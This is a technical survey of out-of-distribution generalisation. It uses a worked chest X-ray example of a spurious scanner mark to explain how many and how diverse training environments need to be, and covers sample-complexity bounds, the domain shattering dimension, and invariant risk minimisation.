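# How many training environments out-of-distribution generalisation needs, and whether their diversity can be judged before deployment

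## The problem: learning from a few environments, working in a new one

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform well on data whose probability distribution differs from that of its training data. A model needs this ability when it is trained in one set of places and used in another, such as when a diagnostic system built on images from three hospitals is used in a fourth, or a game-playing agent plays a level it never trained on. A common approach is to train on several sources of data, called environments or domains, in the hope that patterns common to all of them will also hold in a new one. Researchers have studied this approach, known as domain generalisation, for more than a decade and have proposed many training methods. Whichever method they use, developers still have to ask how many environments training needs, how those environments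 must differ, and whether anyone can tell before deployment that they differ enough.

### A mark in the corner of the X-ray

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospitals, A and B. Both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner, which stamps a small mark in the corner of the image, so the mark tends to go with the disease. Hospital C, where the classifier will be used, takes its portable scanner out to village clinics for routine screening, and there the mark tends to go with health. Half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia, and A and B supply equal numbers of images. Two simple rules then have the following accuracies:

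| Rule | Hospital A | Hospital B | A and B pooled | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the lungs | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by the mark | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

The figures are invented, but their proportions are those of a test with coloured digits that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues devised in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019).

On the pooled data, the mark is a more accurate predictor than the lungs. If the two signals err independently, the most accurate yes-or-no rule uses the mark alone, because the mark is more likely to be right when they disagree. Testing this rule on new images from A and B would confirm its 85 per cent accuracy, but at C it does far worse than chance.

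The training data do contain one clue. The lungs are equally reliable at both hospitals, while the reliability of the mark drops from 90 to 80 per cent. Pooling the data removes this clue because it discards the record of which image came from which hospital. If the mark had been right 85 per cent of the time at both hospitals, the data would not have contained this clue even before pooling.

A similar problem occurs with real hospital data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2 per cent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2 per cent did. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance, 1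 is perfect). The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two training hospitals apart. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861, while the network scored only 0.805 when tested on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. In Indiana the network lost the advantage of knowing the hospital, but its score there was still higher than either of these single-hospital scores.

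To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues ran a further experiment in the same study. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the loss there is uncertain, but the gain on the training hospitals plainly did not carry over.

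Corner marks also occur in real X-rays. Zech's team trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. This proves that the token identifies the hospital, but not whether the pneumonia network used it. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested the use of such marks more directly by altering the images. When they swapped the left–right markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches.

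Newer networks have not solved the problem. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a component of an image model that attended to corner text rather than lungs in 123 of 200 X-rays. After full retraining on medical images, it still did so in 121 of those 123. Their evidence concerns only attention, because disabling the component in a working classifier changed its predictions no more often on the affected images than on the rest. They attribute this to redundancy, but it might equally mean that the text had little influence on the diagnosis. The choice of network may also matter less than the data. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison across four X-ray collections in which no architecture was consistently robust.

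### Environments and features

An environment is a source of data with its own probability distribution. Each hospital in the example is an environment, and hospital C is the target environment, the unseen one where the model will be used. Pᵉ(X, Y) is the distribution of inputs X and correct answers Y in environment e, and Rᵉ(f) is the average error of a model f there. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train, pools the data from all training environments and picks the f with the lowest average error on them. OOD generalisation means a low Rᵉ(f) in environments outside the training set.

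An invariant feature is a property of the input that has the same relation to the correct answer in every environment. The signs in the lungs are invariant because a patient who shows them has a 75 per cent chance of pneumonia at A, B and C. A spurious feature, such as the mark, predicts the answer in some environments but not in others. The chance of pneumonia when the mark is present is 90 per cent at A, 80 per cent at B and 10 per cent at C.

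"Spurious" here means only "unstable". Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word because an unstable feature may be a genuine effect of the thing being predicted. For example, doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in the image is excellent evidence of the condition on a ward, but it doesn't help diagnose a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department.

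In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, an environment is something the agent interacts with, such as a game level, a simulated kitchen, or a mock office with files and email. It too has a distribution, over what the agent observes and what reward follows each action, although the agent's own behaviour partly determines what it observes. Spurious features also occur here. If the exit is on the right in every training level, an agent that always runs right collects as much reward as one that looks for the exit. Environments are easier to add than in medicine, because a program can generate thousands of levels by a known procedure, whereas each additional hospital requires another negotiation over patient data.

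### More data, more environments, or more difference

"Train on more data" can mean more images from A and B, more hospitals, or hospitals that are less alike. These do different things.

A million extra images from A and B would confirm more precisely that the mark is right 85 per cent of the time on the pool, but ERM would still rely on it. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from every environment and still find that methods designed to discard spurious features can fail.

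Adding more hospitals may not help either. If a hundred hospitals all had the same scanner and the same habits, a model trained on them would be as likely to rely on the mark as one trained on two. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that random splits of one dataset follow the same distribution, so they are not diverse environments, however many there are. They also warn against splitting a dataset on an arbitrary variable to make the environments differ, because this can destroy the invariant relation. For example, sorting the X-rays by diagnosis would produce two very different environments, but every patient in one of them would be sick regardless of how their lungs looked.

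Environment diversity is how much the training environments differ in ways that expose spurious features. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude from a mathematical model that diversity matters more than the number of environments, and that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

But some differences between training environments make a model worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on data from one hospital with models trained on data from two, using four public X-ray collections and nine diagnostic labels. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever subgroup the model handles worst. The subgroups were the patients with and without the condition at each of the two hospitals. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group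 accuracy in 43 per cent of cases. Since a second hospital also brings more images, they repeated the comparison with the total held fixed, and the share rose to 51 per cent, so the extra images had been masking part of the harm. They propose that when disease rates differ between hospitals, the hospital itself becomes a spurious feature, as Zech's cohorts illustrate. The tests used the same two hospitals as the training, so they do not measure performance at a new one. They do show that a difference in disease rates can create a shortcut, unlike a difference in the mark's reliability, which reveals an existing one.

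### Two promises about the new hospital

A developer who says a classifier will work at new hospitals could be promising either of two things, and the number of training hospitals needed depends on which.

The population promise is good performance in a new hospital, assuming that it and the training hospitals are random draws from the same population. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, make this assumption and aim for low average error over the population. But Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 25 per cent could come from a classifier that is perfect in three quarters of environments and always wrong in the rest. They instead require tolerable error in nearly every environment: Pr[Rᵉ(f) ≤ τ] ≥ 1 − γ, where τ is the highest error the developer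 will accept and γ is the share of environments allowed to exceed it. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, adopt a similar goal as a compromise between average and worst-case performance.

The invariance promise covers any new hospital, however odd, provided that the invariant relation between lungs and disease still holds there. It does not rely on a population of hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues express it as minimising the largest Rᵉ(f) over all environments that meet this condition, including hypothetical ones. Some such condition is needed because, as Eastwood and colleagues note, nobody can guarantee worst-case performance without a limit on how environments may differ.

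A different model may be better under each promise. Suppose the mark rule is right 85 per cent of the time at 95 per cent of a country's hospitals and 10 per cent of the time at the others. It then averages 81 per cent and is more accurate than the lung rule at nineteen hospitals out of twenty, which makes it the better model under the population promise but unacceptable under the invariance promise. DeGrave and colleagues' data contain a somewhat similar case. In both of their datasets, a medically irrelevant difference in how patients were positioned was associated with COVID-19 status, so a model could use that difference at a new hospital and still score well.

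The population promise requires fewer hospitals when they are more alike. Dwork and colleagues observe that very few environments suffice when all of them are similar, even if the set of candidate models is complex. Similarity makes the invariance promise harder to meet, because if the mark has the same relationship to the diagnosis in every hospital, comparing hospitals cannot show that it is spurious. In the linear model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, a method that searches for invariant features succeeds only if the environments outnumber the dimensions along which spurious features can vary. It would therefore need at least two hospitals for one mark and at least fifty-one for fifty separate marks.

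How the developer chooses the hospitals also matters. In the imaginary country, a developer who samples at random needs 59 hospitals for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one where the mark reverses, but a developer who knows what to look for needs to find only one such hospital.

Many researchers combine the two assumptions to some extent. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026), for instance, draws unseen environments from a distribution and also assumes that all environments share an underlying structure. Either assumption can fail. A scanner released next year does not belong to any population the developer sampled. The relation between lungs and diagnosis is also less fixed than the example suggests. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility.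 The other hospitals used a stricter standard, so identical lungs could receive different labels.

### What "before deployment" rules out

Judging the training environments before deployment means judging them without target data. On any reading, this rules out labelled target data, because with a few hundred diagnosed X-rays from hospital C, the developer could simply measure the accuracy there. It also rules out using target data indirectly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who introduced the DomainBed benchmark in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call it methodologically unsound to choose a model's settings by its results on the test environment.

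Definitions of domain generalisation differ on whether developers may use unlabelled data from the target environment. The strict definition excludes unlabelled as well as labelled target data, and *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes domain generalisation as "strictly test-agnostic". The looser definition allows unlabelled target data, as in Blanchard and colleagues' formulation of the problem, which uses an unlabelled sample from the target to adjust the classifier. In *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023), the model takes in unlabelled inputs one by one as they arrive.

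Unlabelled X-rays from hospital C would show immediately if its scanner stamped every image or none. They would also reveal the reversal in the table. If the two signals err independently, the mark and the lungs point to the same diagnosis in 70 per cent of patients at A, 65 per cent at B and only 30 per cent at C. But the X-rays would not show which signal had stopped tracking the disease. A developer that does not yet know which hospitals it will sell to has no such X-rays, so only the strict reading is available to it. A diversity diagnostic, a number computed from the training environments alone to indicate whether they are diverse enough, also has to work without data from the new hospital.

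## Theory when environments are sampled at random

Under the population promise, the developer has a random sample of hospitals and wants to know about the rest, much as an ordinary medical study uses a sample of patients to learn about other patients. Theorists can therefore reuse the standard mathematics of learning from random samples, treating each environment as one example.

### One population, two stages of sampling

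Blanchard, Lee and Scott set out the model in 2011. The training environments and the target are drawn independently from the same population of environments, and labelled examples are then drawn from each training environment. According to Dwork and colleagues, the motivating problem was to identify types of blood cell from measurements of single cells. Each patient was an environment, and the classifier had to work on a new patient.

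Blanchard and his later co-authors proved that their method approaches the lowest achievable average error as the numbers of environments and examples grow, but they did not establish how fast. Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger obtained a rate for a different method in *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023). They assume that, apart from noise, a single linear operation maps each environment's input distribution to the best predictor for that environment. With n training environments, their bound on the excess error then falls at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, depending on the problem. Both methods use unlabelled data from the target environment.

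Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, analyse the strict version of the problem, with no target data. They observe that if a developer keeps only one example from each training environment, those examples are independent draws from the whole population, so any ordinary learning guarantee applies to them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which never errs at any hospital. With one X-ray from each of 199 hospitals, the textbook bound gives 95 per cent confidence that a rule which fits all the X-rays has an average error of at most 5 per cent.

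Garg and colleagues find this result somewhat dissatisfying, because one would hope that more examples per environment would help. They then show that grouping examples by environment can improve predictions. In one experiment, the task was to classify university web pages by type, such as student or course pages. Their algorithm discarded features that were highly predictive at one university but not at another, which improved its predictions at further universities.

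### What an average hides

The one-example trick works because the average error over environments equals the error on a mixture of them. ERM minimises this average, so it can favour a rule whose error varies across environments over one whose error is the same in all of them. Dwork and colleagues compare a rule with 30 per cent error in every environment and a rule with no errors in half of them and 50 per cent error in the other half. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25 per cent.

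The two goals differ less when the average error is very low, because few environments can then have a high error. With an average of 1 per cent, at most one environment in thirty can have an error above 30 per cent, whereas with an average of 25 per cent, up to five in six can. But meeting the stricter goal does not guarantee a better average. A classifier with at most 30 per cent error in 95 per cent of environments could still average 33.5 per cent.

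For the stricter goal, Eastwood and colleagues have the developer fix the share of environments that must meet the error limit, say 95 per cent, instead of fixing the limit τ itself. The developer then looks for the classifier with the lowest error limit that this share of environments can meet. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the limit measured on the training environments converges to the limit in the population, though they concede that a precise estimate takes many environments.

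### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues define the domain sample complexity as the smallest number of sampled environments a learner needs so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error exceeds τ in at most a share γ of the population of environments. Their only assumption about how environments are related is that some candidate classifier has an error of at most τ − α in every environment. The margin α is the gap between the best candidate's error and the highest error the developer will accept.

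The number of training environments needed depends on how freely a classifier's success can vary between environments, which the domain shattering dimension measures. A classifier passes in an environment if its error is below τ − α, fails if its error is above τ, and does neither if its error is in between. The candidate classifiers shatter a set of environments if, for every possible pattern of passes and fails across the set, at least one candidate produces that pattern. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set they shatter.

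The three hospitals from the X-ray example are enough to work this out by hand. Let τ be 30 per cent and α 4 points, so that a rule passes with an error below 26 per cent. The developer has four candidate rules, with these errors:

| Rule | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the lungs | 25% | 25% | 25% | pass, pass, pass |
| Go by the mark | 10% | 20% | 90% | pass, pass, fail |
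| Go against the mark | 90% | 80% | 10% | fail, fail, pass |
| Call everyone healthy | 50% | 50% | 50% | fail, fail, fail |

All four patterns occur at A and C: pass at both, pass at A only, pass at C only, and fail at both. The rules therefore shatter this pair, and a rule that passes at A may still fail at C. They do not shatter A and B, because no rule passes at one and fails at the other. Shattering all three hospitals would take eight patterns, and four rules can produce at most four, so the dimension is 2. Adding a hundred hospitals where every rule has the same errors as at A would not change it.

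A wider margin lowers the dimension. With α at 10 points, a rule must have an error below 20 per cent to pass. The lung rule no longer passes, no rule passes at both A and C, and the dimension drops to 1. But no rule then passes everywhere, which violates the theory's assumption that one does.

### How many environments are enough

Dwork and colleagues analyse a variant of ERM that estimates every candidate's error in each training environment and picks the candidate whose worst error is smallest. Trained on A and B, it would choose the mark, because the mark's worst error is 20 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the lungs. Trained on all three, it would choose the lungs. It protects against a reversal of the mark only if the sample includes a hospital where this happens.

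If a rule's error exceeds 30 per cent at more than 5 per cent of hospitals, the chance that a random sample of n hospitals includes none of these is less than 0.95ⁿ. For four such rules, the chance of missing at least one is less than 4 × 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent at 86 hospitals, so 86 are enough. For a thousand rules, 194 are enough. Both figures assume enough X-rays to know each rule's error at each sampled hospital.

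A neural network has far too many possible settings to count in this way, and the domain shattering dimension d takes the place of the count. Dwork and colleagues prove (their Theorem 4.1) that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the population where the chosen classifier's error exceeds τ is at most

constant × (d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

Doubling the number of environments therefore roughly halves the share of bad ones. Their lower bound (Theorem 4.4) shows that no algorithm can do much better, since the share γ that it can guarantee is at least

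constant × (d + log(1/δ)) / n.

The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which most draws are useless. With probability 1 − 4γ, a draw gives an easy environment where every candidate classifier is perfect. The remaining probability is spread evenly over d hard environments. Each hard environment has two possible versions, and a coin toss decides which one exists. A classifier that does well in one version does badly in the other, and the other environments don't reveal which version exists. The learner therefore has to see about half of the hard environments, although only a share 4γ of its draws produce one. The proof gives a minimum of d/(16γ) environments, or 125 if d is 100 and γ is 5 per cent.

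The two bounds do not match exactly. The lower bound applies to a slightly stricter error threshold, about 27 per cent in the hospital example instead of 30. It may also require adding a few artificial environments to the family. Without them, the dimension can overstate how many training environments are needed. For example, if no two environments have any inputs in common, a learner that knows the possible environments in advance can combine the best answers for each and needs no training environments. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether unlabelled target data could reduce the number needed.

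### The link to VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the classical measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Consider rules that call a patient sick if their temperature is above some cut-off. These rules can give a single patient either label, but no cut-off labels the cooler of two patients sick and the warmer one healthy, so their VC dimension is 1. For linear classifiers with p input variables, it is p + 1. The number of examples that ordinary learning needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

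Dwork and colleagues prove that the domain shattering dimension is at most a constant times V log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, and they construct cases that reach this size. Any set of classifiers that can be learned from a finite number of examples can therefore also be learned from a finite number of environments. A modern network's VC dimension is typically at least on the order of its number of weights. The bound is therefore of little practical use for a network with millions of weights, because a developer who relied on it would need data from more hospitals than exist.

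The true dimension can be far lower if environments resemble one another. If no candidate classifier's error differs by more than α between any two environments, none can pass in one and fail in another, and the dimension is at most 1. If the environments fall into ten groups and this condition holds within each, the dimension is at most ten, however complex the network. Environments are similar in this sense when the candidates' errors are similar, so two hospitals whose images look quite different count as alike if every candidate does about equally well at both.

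The margin is essential to these results. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies classifiers that output a set of possible labels, such as two or three diagnoses. A classifier fails in an environment if, for any diagnosis, its sets leave out that diagnosis for too many of the patients who have it. The paper uses a single threshold, with no margin between pass and fail, and proves that linear classifiers with two or more inputs can then shatter any number of environments.

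Their construction relies on tiny differences between a pass and a fail. If the sets must include the right diagnosis for 90 per cent of patients, the difference is less than 0.002 percentage points with ten environments, and each further environment roughly halves it. A margin rules out such cases, and the halving explains why the bound of Dwork and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

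Tsibulsky and colleagues show that a finite number of environments suffices if the environments are restricted. They assume that the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution whose shape is the same in every environment, although its centre and scale may vary. This is a strong assumption for pixels in an X-ray. Under this assumption, the number of environments that suffices for linear classifiers is proportional to Y²(p + log(Y/δ))/γ², where Y is the number of labels and p the number of inputs.

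### A lower bound for average error

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, set out to prove that a developer who cares only about average error may still need many environments. In their construction, all environments share m possible inputs. Each input has its own biased coin, which is tossed once per environment to decide the input's label there. The best classifier gives each input the label that its coin favours. Unlimited data from one environment show only how the coins fell in that environment, so it takes many environments to tell which label each coin favours.

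Let h be the strength of the bias, from 0 for a fair coin to 1 for a coin that always lands the same way. Wang and colleagues conclude that for the worst such population, and for n no smaller than the VC dimension, any learner's average error exceeds that of the best classifier by at least

constant × min[ (m − 1)/(hn), √((m − 1)/n) ].

To reduce this excess to ε, the learner needs a number of environments proportional to 1/ε if the bias is strong and to 1/ε² if the coins are nearly fair, so the requirement grows polynomially in 1/ε.

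The factor m − 1 makes sense if each training environment covers only one input, and so amounts to one example. It does not fit the case where each environment reveals its labels for all m inputs, because a majority vote across the n environments would then have an excess error of at most about 0.6/√n, however many inputs there were. In both cases, the number of environments needed grows with 1/ε² when the coins are nearly fair.

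This is compatible with the result of Dwork and colleagues, in which the number of environments needed grows only as 1/γ, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their γ is a share of environments, while ε is an amount of error. They also assume that some single classifier is acceptable in every environment with a margin to spare. Nearly fair coins violate this assumption, because any classifier mislabels each input in almost half of all environments. The same contrast appears in ordinary learning theory, where the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε if some candidate classifier is perfect and as 1/ε² if none is.

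Wang and colleagues attribute existing methods' poor results on the DomainBed benchmark to its small number of environments, at most six per dataset. A theorem about the worst possible population cannot establish this for a particular dataset, so they also ran experiments. On coloured digits, where colour is the spurious feature, ERM's accuracy in the target environment rose from 67 per cent with four training environments to 73 per cent with 20 and 74 per cent with 192. Because of label noise, a classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75 per cent.

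Much of this improvement comes from how they sampled the environments. They drew the strength of the link between colour and label uniformly from its whole range, so a colour that favoured one label in some environments favoured the other label elsewhere. As the number of environments grows, these links cancel out in the pooled data, and using colour does less to reduce ERM's training error. Colour was uninformative in the target environment, as it is on average over the population. The experiment therefore supports the population promise, but more environments would not have helped in this way if colour had favoured the same label in all of them, as the mark does at hospitals A and B.

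### How many examples each environment needs

The lower bound of Wang and colleagues allows unlimited data from each environment, and the upper bound of Dwork and colleagues relies on good estimates of every candidate's error. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, tries to work out how much data is enough. The proposed requirement for k, the average number of examples per environment, has the form

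k ≥ a/(ε²n) + b/ε.

Here ε is how far the average training error may exceed that of each environment's own best classifier, a depends on the desired confidence, and b grows with the VC dimension. The first term falls in inverse proportion to the number of environments, but the second remains as a floor.

With the values that Zheng uses for illustration and ε at 0.1, the formula becomes 921/n + 50. It understates what Zheng's own error bound requires, because the derivation drops a positive term:

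| Training environments | Examples each, by the formula | Examples each, by the full bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 971 | 1,941 |
| 10 | 142 | 275 |
| 100 | 59 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 50 |

The proof has a more serious problem. Zheng allows each environment to have a different best classifier, but then assumes that the single classifier trained on the pooled data fits the data at least as well as all of these separate classifiers. Hospitals A and C are a counterexample. Going by the mark gives 10 per cent error at A, and going against it gives 10 per cent at C, but the best single rule in the table has 25 per cent error at both. The excess error is 15 points even with unlimited X-rays, whereas Zheng's bound on it shrinks to zero.

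The argument holds only if one classifier is best in every environment. In that case, Garg and colleagues' observation shows that one example per environment is enough if there are enough environments. The minimum number of examples per environment therefore comes from the method of proof, and a developer with fewer examples per hospital need not conclude that training will fail. Zheng reports no experiments that might show what happens in practice.

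For the stricter goal of low error in nearly every environment, the number of examples needed per environment rises instead of falling as environments are added. In both Dwork's and Tsibulsky's analyses, it grows with the logarithm of the number of environments. Sampling errors partly cancel when a learner averages over environments, but when it must judge each one separately, every additional environment is another chance of drawing a misleading sample.

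Zheng's bound on the error in new environments also has a term that measures how far the training environments are from the target. For each pair of a training and a target environment, it adds the distance between their data to the distance between their best classifiers' predictions taken together with the true labels, and it averages these sums over all pairs. More environments or more examples do not necessarily reduce the term. It is 0.42 in Zheng's numerical illustration, where the largest possible loss is 1. It cannot be estimated from training data, because every distance involves the target. Zheng writes that "there is nothing we can do about this term". The distances among the training environments would give some indication of what to expect if the target came from the same population, but Zheng does not assume a population.

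### What the developer does not know

A developer would need to know the domain shattering dimension to turn any of these theorems into a number of hospitals. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that, like the VC dimension, it is generally difficult to compute. It also depends on environments that the developer has not seen. In the worked example, hospitals A and B alone give a dimension of 1, and adding C raises it to 2. An estimate from the training environments will therefore be too low exactly when an important kind of hospital is missing from them. The upper bound also contains an unspecified constant, so knowing the dimension would not be enough to calculate a number from it.

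The developer also cannot confirm that any candidate is acceptable everywhere. A low worst-case error across the training hospitals is encouraging but not proof, because the mark rule also achieves it at A and B.

Developers also do not usually sample hospitals at random. Five hospitals in one chain that buy the same scanner are not five independent draws. The problem of carrying research from well-funded flagship institutions to remote communities inspired Dwork and colleagues. The theorem does not apply to that problem if only the flagships supply training data, because they are not a random sample of a population that includes remote clinics.

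The method of Eastwood and colleagues has the same difficulty estimating how bad the rarest environments are. The raw training results imply that no hospital has a higher error than the worst one in the sample. They therefore smooth the distribution of errors so that it extends beyond the worst observed value. How far it extends depends on the smoothing rule, so choosing a rule means making an assumption about hospitals that are not in the data.

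## Theory of when environments expose a spurious feature

Under the invariance promise, even a large random sample of hospitals gives no guarantee, because a spurious feature that misleads at one hospital in a million still breaks the promise. To keep the promise, the training environments have to expose every spurious feature and every combination of them that a model could use.

### How two hospitals can hide a spurious combination

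Suppose X-rays have two spurious features, the brightness of the corner mark and the blur of the image. Each is a score with random noise of standard deviation 1. A feature's effect is how far its average score rises for sick patients and falls for healthy ones. At hospital 1 the effects of mark and blur are (1, 0), so only the mark tracks the disease. At hospital 2 they are (0, 1).

Comparing the two hospitals exposes each feature when it is considered alone, because its effect is 1 at one hospital and 0 at the other. But the sum of the two scores has an effect of 1 and the same noise at both hospitals, so nothing in the data distinguishes it from an invariant feature. The table adds two more hospitals and a lung score that is right 75 per cent of the time at every hospital. The last row gives the accuracy of the best rule a developer could learn at hospitals 1 and 2 from the lung score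 and the sum.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mark and blur | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Effect of their sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Accuracy of the lungs | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the sum | 76% | 76% | 92% | 8% |
| Accuracy of lungs and sum together | 84% | 84% | 93% | 29% |

A developer with data from only the first two hospitals would see a rule that is 84 per cent accurate at both and have no reason to suspect that it fails at hospital 4. Data from hospital 3 would show that the sum is not invariant, because its effect there is 2 instead of 1, even though the sum is more accurate there than anywhere else.

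A third hospital would not help if its effects were (0.5, 0.5) or (2, −1), because the sum would still have an effect of 1. Even a hundred hospitals would not expose the sum if their two effects always added up to 1. In general, exposing every combination of d_s spurious features through their effects takes at least d_s + 1 environments, and no weighted sum of the effects can be the same in all of them.

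### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), that looks for invariant features. It splits a model into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. IRM then solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier for Φ in each training environment.

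Whether the mark satisfies the condition depends on the error measure. If the classifier gave only yes-or-no answers, "go by the mark" would be the best use of the mark at both hospital A and hospital B, so the mark would satisfy the condition. Arjovsky and colleagues use measures such as squared error, under which the best prediction is a probability. For patients with the mark, that probability differs between A and B, so no single classifier that uses the mark is best at both. IRM therefore has to drop the mark, whereas the lungs satisfy the condition.

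This condition is hard to impose exactly, so the practical version of IRM replaces it with a penalty based on how quickly the error in each environment would change if the model scaled all its predictions up or down slightly. The penalty is zero when no slight rescaling would reduce the error in any environment.

IRM also requires a record of which hospital each X-ray came from. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that pooled data alone cannot identify the invariant features, using a counterexample with the same proportions as hospitals A and B. In the pooled data, one feature agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent. The pooled data would be identical whether the first feature is invariant and the second varies between 80 and 90 per cent, or the second is invariant and the first varies between 70 and 80 per cent.

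Lin and colleagues built a dataset of coloured digits for each case. IRM trained with environment labels scored 66.4 per cent on the first dataset's test environment and 84.7 per cent on the second's. A method that infers the environments from pooled data scored 67.2 per cent and 17.8 per cent, because its built-in assumptions suited only the first dataset.

Arjovsky and colleagues also gave the first count of how many environments IRM needs. For linear problems, they proved that a relation which is invariant across the training environments is invariant everywhere if there are more than

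d − r + d/r

training environments, where d is the number of input variables and r is the number of independent features that the representation keeps. The environments must also be in "linear general position", which roughly means that each one rules out some candidate solution that the others leave open.

They call this count pessimistic because two environments were often sufficient in their experiments. For the coloured digits, the count of d_s + 1 is also two, since colour is the only spurious feature. In another experiment, with ten spurious features and only three training environments, IRM still estimated the invariant relation more accurately than ERM. Those environments differed in their amount of noise. Changing the noise alters how well every spurious feature, and every combination of them, predicts the answer, so a few noise levels can expose ten features at once.

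### Assumptions that reduce the number

Rosenfeld and colleagues use a simple linear model to derive the requirement that environments outnumber the d_s spurious dimensions. At hospital e, the spurious features have average y·μₑ and noise variance σₑ², where y is +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. The image is a linear mixture of these features and the invariant ones. In this model, IRM generally finds the best invariant predictor with d_s + 1 training environments, but not with d_s.

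The proof that fewer environments are not enough generalises the example of hospitals 1 and 2. If there are at most d_s environments and their effects are linearly independent, some combination of spurious features has an effect proportional to its noise variance in every environment. The best weight for that combination is then the same everywhere, so it satisfies IRM's condition. The combination also carries extra information about the diagnosis, so IRM includes it to lower the training error. On its own, such a combination can even predict the diagnosis more accurately than the invariant features, as the sum does at hospitals 1 and 2.

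For images, the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues is far lower than that of Arjovsky and colleagues. If 10 invariant and 50 spurious dimensions are mixed into 10,000 pixels, the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues is 51 environments. The formula of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than 10,990 if the representation keeps only the invariant dimensions.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same threshold by a more direct method. Its first algorithm, ISR-Mean, averages the images of sick patients at each hospital. In the linear model, these averages differ between hospitals only along spurious directions. The algorithm finds the directions in which they vary, discards them, and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. At hospitals 1 and 2 the averages differ only along "more mark, less blur", so the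 classifier can still use the sum of mark and blur. Adding hospital 3 makes the averages vary along that direction too, so the algorithm discards it as well. ISR-Mean avoids IRM's difficult optimisation, but it still needs d_s + 1 environments.

Their second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares the spread of the features instead of their averages, and it needs only two environments. Two are enough because the model assumes that all spurious features at a hospital share one noise level, and ISR-Cov requires that level to differ between at least two hospitals. The algorithm can then identify all fifty spurious dimensions at once from the difference in spread. If the noise level changed in only forty-nine of them, ISR-Cov would miss the fiftieth.

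The number of environments needed also falls when there are more possible diagnoses. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends ISR-Mean to k classes and reduces the number to about d_s/k + 1, because each class supplies its own set of averages. This works only if the averages for different classes shift in different directions. In the two-class model above, the average for healthy patients is a mirror image of the average for sick ones, so the second class doesn't reduce the number of environments needed.

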